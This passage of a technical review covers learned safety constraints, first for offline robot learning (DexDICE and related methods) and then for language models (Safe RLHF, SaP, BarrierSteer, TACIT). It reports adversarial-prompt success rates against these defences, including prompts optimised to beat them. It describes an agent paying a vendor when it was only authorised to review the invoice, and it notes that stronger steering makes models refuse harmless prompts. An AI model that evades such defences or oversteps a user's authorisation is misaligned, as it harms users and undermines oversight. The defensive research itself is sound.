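TraC stayed about as safe but lost almost half its return. We can't attribute that loss to the cost labels alone, because TraC and CDT also lost the true rewards. FISOR-IL is the more direct test of cost errors, since cost is the only label it needs. It went from the safest method to one of the least safe, while its return rose, as one would expect if the inferred costs missed many violations. (One of the paper's tables lists FISOR-IL's costs in the first run as inferred, but the text describes them as true.)

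A method's performance with true costs is a poor guide to its performance with a learned one. With a learned cost, sorting by trajectory worked much better than deciding step by step which actions are feasible.

### Settings that nobody can test

A learned cost has no natural unit, and small costs on ordinary steps can add up to more than the cost of one clear violation. Even when the learned cost cleanly separates lawful drives from unlawful ones, "at most one violation in a thousand drives" cannot be converted into a limit on it. The learner can use the learned cost of the expert's drives as the limit, as Kim and colleagues did, but that makes sense only if those drives resemble the new ones.

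Researchers who have the true costs avoid this problem. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows the benchmark's usual procedure, which tests each method at three limits: total costs of 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere. These limits are counts in the simulator's units, which a learner with only demonstrations doesn't have.

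Other settings are no easier to choose. Gong and colleagues varied the weight on desirable data relative to undesirable data in a task where a four-legged robot runs in circles. At weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, TraC's cost was 0.98, 0.98, 1.18 and 0.92 times the limit. Only the weight of 1 was unsafe, and a user could not have predicted this from the results at the neighbouring weights.

Testing on held-out recordings helps only a little. It can check whether the cost model classifies recorded drives correctly, but if none of those recordings contains an overtake on the hard shoulder, it won't reveal that the policy will try one. Scoring the policy with the critic that trained it repeats the critic's error, and a second critic trained on the same data is missing the same examples.

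Seo and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much trial runs help. With one fixed setting for every task, their method met the limit on 31 of 38 tasks. When they chose the best of six settings for each task after measuring the true return and cost, it met the limit on 36.

### DexDICE and the support of safe data

That method is DexDICE, which avoids estimating a cost. It learns from a small set of safe but perhaps slow demonstrations, a small set of fast but perhaps unsafe ones, and a large unlabelled set. Let $d_S$, $d_P$ and $d_M$ be the occupancy distributions of the safe, fast and unlabelled data. DexDICE looks for the achievable distribution $d$ that solves

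$$\min_d\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_P) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{supp}(d)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(d_S).$$

The policy should imitate the fast drivers as closely as possible, using only state-action pairs that also occur in the safe data. If cautious drivers take a short cut once in a hundred trips, the policy may take it every time. A penalty on the distance from $d_S$ would pull the policy back towards the slow route.

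The problem has a solution only if some policy can stay entirely among pairs that both groups visit, although no single trajectory has to be both fast and safe. If the fast drivers never do anything that the safe drivers do, every permitted policy has infinite KL divergence from $d_P$.

Like SafeDICE, DexDICE reweights the unlabelled data and then clones it. The weight on a recorded pair is

$$w(s,a) = \exp\Big(\log\frac{d_P(s,a)}{d_M(s,a)} + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}_S(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s) - 1\Big),$$

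where $\mathbb{1}_S$ is 1 inside the estimated safe support and 0 outside. As in SafeDICE, the function $\nu$ lowers the weight of actions that lead to bad states. The learned multiplier $\lambda$ makes an accepted pair $e^\lambda$ times as heavy as an otherwise identical rejected one, or 148 times at $\lambda = 5$. Rejected pairs keep a little weight for any finite $\lambda$.

### Setting the threshold

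The learner has to estimate the safe support from a few demonstrations. DexDICE trains a classifier to distinguish safe from unlabelled data, which gives the ratio $d_S/d_M$, and accepts a pair if its ratio is high enough. This is positive-unlabelled learning with "safe" as the labelled class, but DexDICE doesn't need to know the share of safe behaviour in the unlabelled data because it uses the ratio only to rank pairs.

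The user sets the threshold through $\kappa$, the share of safe pairs that the filter may wrongly reject. With 10,000 recorded safe pairs and $\kappa = 0.01$, DexDICE sorts the pairs by their ratio and puts the threshold at the hundredth lowest, so it rejects fewer than 100 of them. DexDICE needs no unsafe examples to set the threshold, which is therefore one of the few safety settings that an offline learner can calibrate.

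However, it controls only one kind of error. A filter that keeps 99% of safe pairs might also keep most unsafe ones. Seo and colleagues measured how well the ratio separates the two classes on 11 tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ratio beat four standard methods for detecting unfamiliar data on eight of the tasks, with scores from 0.64 to 0.95. On HalfCheetah it scored 0.65, which means that any threshold that keeps 99% of safe pairs also keeps at least a third of the unsafe ones.

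The threshold also restores some of the sensitivity to frequency that the support constraint was meant to remove. Suppose a quick, lawful manoeuvre makes up 0.1% of the safe steps and 5% of the unlabelled ones. Its ratio is only 0.02, so it may be among the first safe steps that the filter rejects, even though fast, lawful behaviour that is rare among cautious drivers is the most important kind for DexDICE to keep.

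### The guarantee and its assumptions

Seo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an ideal policy confined to the accepted pairs never visits the unsafe region. They define this region as every pair that occurs in the unlabelled data but never in safe behaviour. The theorem assumes that:

- no step in the safe demonstrations is unsafe;
- the steps used to set the threshold are independent samples of safe behaviour;
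- the classifier's error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every pair, not just on average;
- the policy visits no pair more than a fixed number of times as often as the unlabelled data do;
- a perfect classifier would give all but the rarest safe pairs a score of at least $\mu$, where $\mu > 2\varepsilon$.

A perfect classifier assigns 0 to any pair that safe demonstrators never visit, so the learned one assigns at most $\varepsilon$. If $\kappa$ is large enough, the threshold is at least $\mu-\varepsilon$, which is greater than $\varepsilon$, so the filter rejects the whole unsafe region. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.3$, unsafe pairs score at most 0.1 and the threshold is at least 0.2.

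"Large enough" means

$$\kappa > \kappa_0 + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of safe steps and $\kappa_0$ is the share of safe behaviour that a perfect classifier would score at $\mu$ or below. The main experiments used $\kappa = 0.01$ and ten safe trajectories. Even if $\kappa_0$ were zero, 95% confidence would require more than 18,000 independent steps. Ten trajectories of 1,000 steps provide 10,000, and neighbouring steps are far from independent. At that size the formula allows a confidence of at most 73%, so the theorem explains why the method might work but doesn't certify the policies in the experiments.

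The theorem also does not cover the trained policy because the policy is a Gaussian, a bell curve over possible actions that gives some probability to every action. Across six tasks, an average of 14.9% of the policy's steps were outside the estimated support, and on HalfCheetah the figure was 38%.

Seo and colleagues corrected each action before the robot carried it out, moving it in small steps towards a higher classifier score until the filter accepted it. This cut the share of steps outside the support to 0.9%, while the average return fell from 0.65 to 0.62 and the average cost from 0.45 to 0.36. The correction can fail if the robot reaches a state where no action is acceptable.

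A higher classifier score doesn't necessarily mean a safer action. On HalfCheetah, the correction reduced the share of steps outside the support from 38% to 0.07%, but the true cost only fell from 0.26 to 0.25. Either most of the rejected actions were harmless, or the correction replaced them with actions that scored higher without being safer. The second possibility would be the lorry problem again, with a classifier score in place of a cost.

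### DexDICE's results

In the main comparison, the learner had ten safe trajectories, ten fast ones and the whole DSRL dataset without labels. The "best safe method" column counts the tasks on which a method earned the highest return among those that met the limit, including near-ties:

| Method | Limit met | Best safe method | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 31 of 38 | 19 | 0.45 |
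| DemoDICE-S | 32 of 38 | 9 | 0.32 |
| DemoDICE-U | 12 of 38 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Cloning the fast demonstrations | 5 of 38 | 1 | 0.55 |

The two versions of DemoDICE replace the support constraint with a penalty for differing from the distribution of safe demonstrations. DemoDICE-S was as safe as DexDICE, so DexDICE's only advantage over it here is that it performs the task better while staying within the limit.

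Seo and colleagues attribute the difference to the support constraint, but DemoDICE-S also reweights only the ten safe trajectories, while DexDICE can draw on the entire dataset. Comparing DexDICE with DemoDICE-U is a better test of the constraint because both use the same unlabelled data, and DemoDICE-U was much less safe. However, both versions of DemoDICE used a single fixed penalty strength, and a stronger penalty might have made DemoDICE-U safer.

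The way the support is estimated strongly affects the policy's cost. On a task where a point robot circles between boundaries, DexDICE's cost was 0.27 times the limit, while the four other ways of estimating the support gave costs between 2.8 and 4.8 times the limit. In separate tests on six tasks, DexDICE did poorly when it had only two safe trajectories, and when only 5% of the fast trajectories were also safe.

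An exploratory comparison added methods that need other kinds of data. SafeDICE, which learned from unsafe demonstrations, broke the limit on 20 of the 38 tasks. Seo and colleagues suggest that its unsafe examples covered too little of the unsafe region, leaving gaps for the policy to exploit. ICSDICE, given the true rewards, broke the limit on 22 tasks, and COptiDICE, given the true rewards and costs, broke it on 19. DexDICE's settings in this comparison were chosen afterwards for each task, so its seven failures with the fixed setting are a fairer comparison with the other methods' results.

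### The robot trial

Seo and colleagues also trained policies for a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. One person recorded 114 runs with a joystick. The labelled sets were ten fast, aggressive runs and ten slow, careful ones. A violation was any moment when the robot's laser scanner measured an obstacle within 65 cm.

| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Time to goal | Share of time in violation |
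|---|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |
| DemoDICE-U | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.7% |
| Cloning the careful runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.8% |
| FISOR-IL with inferred costs | 8 of 10 | 16.9 s | 4.9% |
| Cloning fast runs after filtering | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.4% |

This is rare evidence from human demonstrations and real hardware. The filtered clone had the most violations, which Seo and colleagues attribute to an overly permissive filter. But ten runs in one arena is a small test. The difference between ten successes and eight could easily be chance, and a policy that failed a quarter of the time would still complete all ten runs in about one of every 18 such tests.

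The trial was not a pure test of offline learning either, because the researchers first checked candidate policies in a simulator they had calibrated to the robot and its arena, with 250 runs per method. This was a sensible way to protect the hardware, but someone who has only recordings cannot do it. The researchers also set $\kappa$ to 0.2, twenty times the value in the main comparison.

### When the true cost chooses the examples

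DSRL has no demonstrators who were trying to be careful or fast. Seo and colleagues made their safe set from trajectories whose true total cost was below 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task. Their fast set contained trajectories with higher returns than 90% of the safe ones. DexDICE never receives these numbers, but they determine its training examples.

The same simulator cost sorts the examples and later scores the policy, by default with the same limit, so the labels are more consistent than human judgements. A person sorting real drives might overlook a near miss, or disagree with a colleague about how close is too close. Seo and colleagues tested part of this problem on six tasks by moving the cost cutoff used for sorting to between half and one and a half times the limit. DexDICE stayed within the original limit every time, so it did not need the cutoff and the limit to match exactly.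 When they moved the cutoff for "fast", DexDICE broke the limit in 3 of 30 cases.

Random labelling errors may be more damaging. When Liu and colleagues relabelled some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, several methods with access to costs performed much worse. DexDICE tolerated moderate contamination of its safe set on one task, but it had 200 safe and 200 fast trajectories for that task rather than ten of each.

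Selecting by total cost also breaks the first assumption of DexDICE's theorem. A trajectory below a limit of 40 can contain dozens of unsafe steps, all of which become part of the "safe" support. Meeting the limit is therefore a modest achievement. On the Safety Gymnasium tasks, DexDICE's average cost is 0.71 times the limit, or about 28 units where the limit is 40. These policies keep violations to a tolerated number, and the benchmark is little evidence of how well they would follow rules that must never be broken.

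The SafeMIL and OSIL experiments take their unsafe examples from the top of the cost range, which can also make a method look better than it is. An unsafe drive with one brief violation would be a harder and probably more typical example.

The recordings also depend heavily on the true cost, because the programs that produced them had trained on it under many different limits. The unlabelled data therefore contain behaviour at every level of caution, including some that is fast and only just within the limit. A fleet of ordinary drivers might never record that behaviour, and an offline method that needs to find it in the data would then have nothing to copy.

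## Cost models for language models trained on safe and unsafe responses

Recorded behaviour is rarely scarce when the agent writes text, because developers can ask a language model for as many new responses as they like. The training objectives carry over almost unchanged. A language model is a policy that repeatedly chooses the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe this as a constrained Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far. With a prompt as the starting state, the terms match up as follows:

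| Control task | Text |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Prompt |
| Action | Next token |
| Trajectory | Complete response |
| Reward | Helpfulness |
| Cost | Harmfulness |
| Unsafe demonstration | Response labelled harmful |

The next state is the old text with one token added, so nobody has to learn the dynamics.

### Safe RLHF's cost model

Developers often make language models more helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn a high reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate cost model for harm.

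Crowdworkers labelled three to six sampled responses to each prompt as harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of responses by helpfulness and separately by harmfulness. The more helpful response in a pair can also be the more harmful one, as when it fully answers a dangerous question. Separating the two judgements also made crowdworkers agree more often, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference.

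Let $C(x,y)$ be the cost of response $y$ to prompt $x$. In each pair, $y^+$ is the more harmful response and $y^-$ the less harmful one. The label $s(y)$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one. The loss is the average over pairs of

$$\underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y^+)-C(x,y^-)\big)}_{\text{ranking}}\;\underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(s(y^+)\,C(x,y^+)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s(y^-)\,C(x,y^-)\big)}_{\text{labels}}.$$

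The ranking term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which stays the same if every cost rises by the same amount. The label term pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Suppose a harmful response costs 2 and a harmless one −2:

| Added to both costs | Harmful response | Harmless response | Ranking loss | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −5 | 0.018 | 1.320 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.254 |
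| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.018 | 1.320 |

Dai and colleagues interpret each label as an extra comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the added constant to zero shows that, at the best value of the constant, the average of $\sigma(C)$ over the training pairs equals the share of responses labelled harmful. So $\sigma(C)$ is roughly a probability of harm, with even odds at a cost of zero.

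### Training under the constraint

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Since they could not guarantee this for every possible response, they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where $R$ is the learned reward and a larger $d$ demands more caution. An adjustable multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit, as in the penalty methods for control.

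Harmless responses have negative costs here, so they can offset harmful ones. A formula from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, makes this easy to see. If training also penalises the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with strength $\beta$, the best policy for a fixed multiplier is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

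Suppose the original model gives two responses equally often, and $\beta = 1$. The harmful response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the harmless one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With $\lambda = 0$, the new policy gives the harmful response 88% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it gives both equally often and the average cost is zero, which meets the limit for $d = 0$ even though half the responses are harmful. Setting $d = 1.5$ raises $\lambda$ to about 0.99 and cuts the harmful share to 12.5%.

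In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. The drop was large partly because Alpaca-7B was so unsafe to begin with. Crowdworkers also found the final model much more helpful. Seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than the adjustable multiplier. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a related dataset, also reports lower costs after this kind of training, but a learned cost model produced those scores.

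*BSO* (2026) describes the Safe RLHF pipeline as complex and computationally intensive because it requires training several models and then running reinforcement learning. The paper also covers alternatives that train directly on ranked pairs with added safety labels.

### Disputes about the loss

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the rankings can outweigh the labels, because a prompt with $k$ responses yields $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. They say that with as few as five responses, the rankings can raise the cost of a response that people labelled safe above zero.

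The loss that Dai and colleagues published is less lopsided than this. Every pair includes the labels of both its responses, so five responses produce 10 comparisons and 20 label terms. Suppose all five are harmless and start with a cost of zero. For the one ranked most harmful, the ranking terms at first push the cost up exactly as hard as the label terms push it down. As the other four costs fall, the upward push weakens and this cost falls below zero too. The two terms therefore don't conflict in this case if the model can set each cost separately. A real network shares parameters between responses, so it may still make the error.

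Pandit and colleagues also found that the cost model reacts to keywords. It gave a cost of 0.80 to a reply that mentioned lockpicks but advised calling a locksmith. They replaced it with a classifier trained only on "harmful" and "harmless" labels, and the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty on any excess over the limit. People preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons. Dai and colleagues, however, had found that using a classifier's output as the cost improved harmlessness much less than their combined loss did. Pandit and colleagues also changed the training data and the penalty, so their result does not show which loss is better.

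*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) identifies a more serious problem, which also affects robots. Labels show which side of the limit a trajectory is on, but not how far it is from the limit. Suppose the limit is 20, four trajectories cost 10 each and a fifth costs 100, so the average of 28 exceeds the limit. A model that gives them costs of −1, −1, −1, −1 and 2 gets every ranking and label right, yet its average of −0.4 appears safe.

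Their remedy is a margin $\delta$, which changes the label loss for unsafe trajectories to $-\log\sigma(C-\delta)$ and so pushes their costs further above zero. Their method, PbCRL, also rewards variation among the learned costs and adjusts $\delta$ during training to match the observed share of violations. The table gives the true cost of the trained policies on three robot tasks:

| Task | Limit | Trained with true costs | Rankings and labels | PbCRL |
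|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

In a preliminary test on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, PbCRL's responses won 82.1% of comparisons on harmlessness, while Safe RLHF's won 76.5%. Another language model judged the comparisons. The robot results are stronger evidence because the simulator supplies the true cost.

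### Limits on the model's internal state

A cost model can also read the language model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that the network computes at each token. Chen and colleagues learn a set of linear limits on it with a method called SaP (Safety Polytope). A small encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into features $f(h)$, and limit $k$ has the cost

$$c_k(h) = \phi_k\cdot f(h) - \xi_k .$$

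The method permits a state if every $c_k$ is zero or less. With a margin $\kappa$, the training loss is

$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\sum_k \max\big(0,\;\kappa + c_k(h)\big) + \sum_{\text{unsafe}} \max\big(0,\;\kappa - c_{z}(h)\big),$$

plus penalties that favour small weights and few active features. A safe example must satisfy every limit, while an unsafe one only has to break the limit $z$ that the algorithm assigns to it. Different limits can therefore specialise in different kinds of harm, and some did so without any category labels.

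SaP does not change the language model's weights. It checks the hidden state before the model generates each token. If the state breaks any limit, SaP looks for the smallest change that satisfies all the limits, and the model computes the next token from the altered state. A barrier function corrects a robot's motor commands in much the same way.

Chen and colleagues tested SaP with nine kinds of adversarial prompts, which are written to draw out harmful responses. SaP reduced the success rate of these prompts from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. However, Ministral-8B often produced incoherent text under attack, so some of its improvement may come from useless responses rather than safe ones.

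Classification accuracy poorly predicted how well a learned constraint worked when used to steer the model. On Llama2-7B, SaP classified 91% of test examples correctly and an ordinary neural network of the same size classified 97%, but steering with the ordinary network gave weaker protection than steering with SaP.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replace the linear limits with neural networks. They train on the hidden state at every token, and each token inherits the label of the whole response, so the harmless opening words of a harmful response count as unsafe. They use a score that is high for safe states, so its negative is the cost $c$ here. If $u_0$ is the change in the hidden state since the previous token, the smallest correction for a single limit has an exact formula:

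$$u = u_0 - \frac{\max\big(0,\;\nabla c\cdot u_0 + \alpha c\big)}{\lVert\nabla c\rVert^2}\,\nabla c .$$

A larger $\alpha$ applies a stronger correction when a state exceeds the limit. The formula avoids SaP's repeated optimisation, so a correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token instead of 140 to 191. Tran and colleagues can also train limits separately and combine them. On Qwen2-1.5B, the share of harmful responses to test prompts fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a limit for one category of harm, and to 0.9% with limits for all 14 categories.

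Each harm category may need only a few linear limits. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents hidden states using few active features. Two linear limits then worked best for 12 of 14 harm categories on Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracy between about 95% and 99%. The test data came from the same source as the training data, and they did not test the limits against adversarial prompts.

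### Agents that use tools

A language model that can send messages or make payments is more like a robot, because its trajectory includes actions that affect the outside world. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that an agent may take an unsafe action and then give a harmless-looking reply, so a cost computed only from the reply would miss the violation.

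Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, describe an agent that pays the right vendor the right amount when the user had only authorised it to review the invoice. To test for this kind of error, they compared pairs of trajectories with the same messages and actions but different tool descriptions. Existing safety classifiers did no better than chance on these pairs, although their hidden states contained enough information to rank up to 94% of the pairs correctly. Unsafe tool use and harmful content also corresponded to nearly perpendicular directions in the hidden states, so a cost model trained on harmful text detects unauthorised payments poorly.

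Their own detector, TACIT, reads the hidden states of a fixed language model and gives the whole trajectory one probability of being unsafe. The table shows its score on six benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives safe and unsafe trajectories equal importance:

| Detector | Trained on all six benchmarks | Tested on a benchmark left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing open classifier, used as published | 62.3 | 61.1 |
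| TACIT, simple linear version | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, best version | 86.2 | 65.7 |

TACIT has a large advantage on familiar kinds of trajectory but a small one on new kinds. Learned constraints for robots have the same weakness where demonstrations are missing. Jiao and Anderson use TACIT only to detect unsafe trajectories, so they do not test whether an agent trained to lower its TACIT score would become safer or learn to evade detection.

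### Where text differs from control

The offline problem is milder for text because researchers can sample harmful responses in a laboratory without anyone acting on them, whereas a crash does damage. Dai and colleagues collected and labelled new responses in each of their three rounds. If the policy produces a response whose harm the cost model underestimates, people can label it before the next round, much as the online loop for robots turns the learner's own violations into training examples. However, Dai and colleagues call the expense of labelling substantial.

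Li and colleagues measured how much new labels help in robot tasks. On the Goal task, where the cost limit was 20, a policy trained with a fixed cost model had a true cost of 22.7. Labelling some of the policy's own trajectories during training reduced the true cost to 18.5.

Instead of retraining the language model, Chittepu and colleagues sample from it, which takes little compute. They sample responses to a small set of prompts and search for the multiplier $\lambda$ that meets the limit. The search is simple because the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases. The system then generates several responses to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$. To change the limit, a developer only has to repeat the search. But for an agent that uses real tools, sampling is safe only if the tool calls are simulated.

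The larger worry for text is that users choose the starting state, which is the prompt. A limit on average cost assumes that prompts come from a fixed distribution. If one prompt in 10,000 produces a harmful response, the average hardly changes, but anyone who finds that prompt can reuse it and share it.

Tran and colleagues tested both defences on types of harmful request that were absent from training. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first with adversarial prompts from a standard benchmark and then with prompts optimised against the defended model:

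| Model | Benchmark: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Optimised: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 67 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 76 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 63 | 25 |

SaP gave almost no protection against the optimised prompts. BarrierSteer helped on every model, but on Gemma-2-9B more than half of these attacks still succeeded on average, and the rate varied widely between runs. Tran and colleagues prove, under a simplified model of how a hidden state changes, that their correction moves the state towards the permitted region. The proof does not show that every state in that region leads to safe text, and an attacker needs only one harmful state that the learned limits permit.

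Stronger correction makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 cut the success rate of optimised prompts from 25% to 5%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless test prompts from 29% to 67% and lowered the MMLU score from 55.7% to 45.9%. Even with $\alpha = 0.01$, the model scored 13.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 24.9% without the defence.
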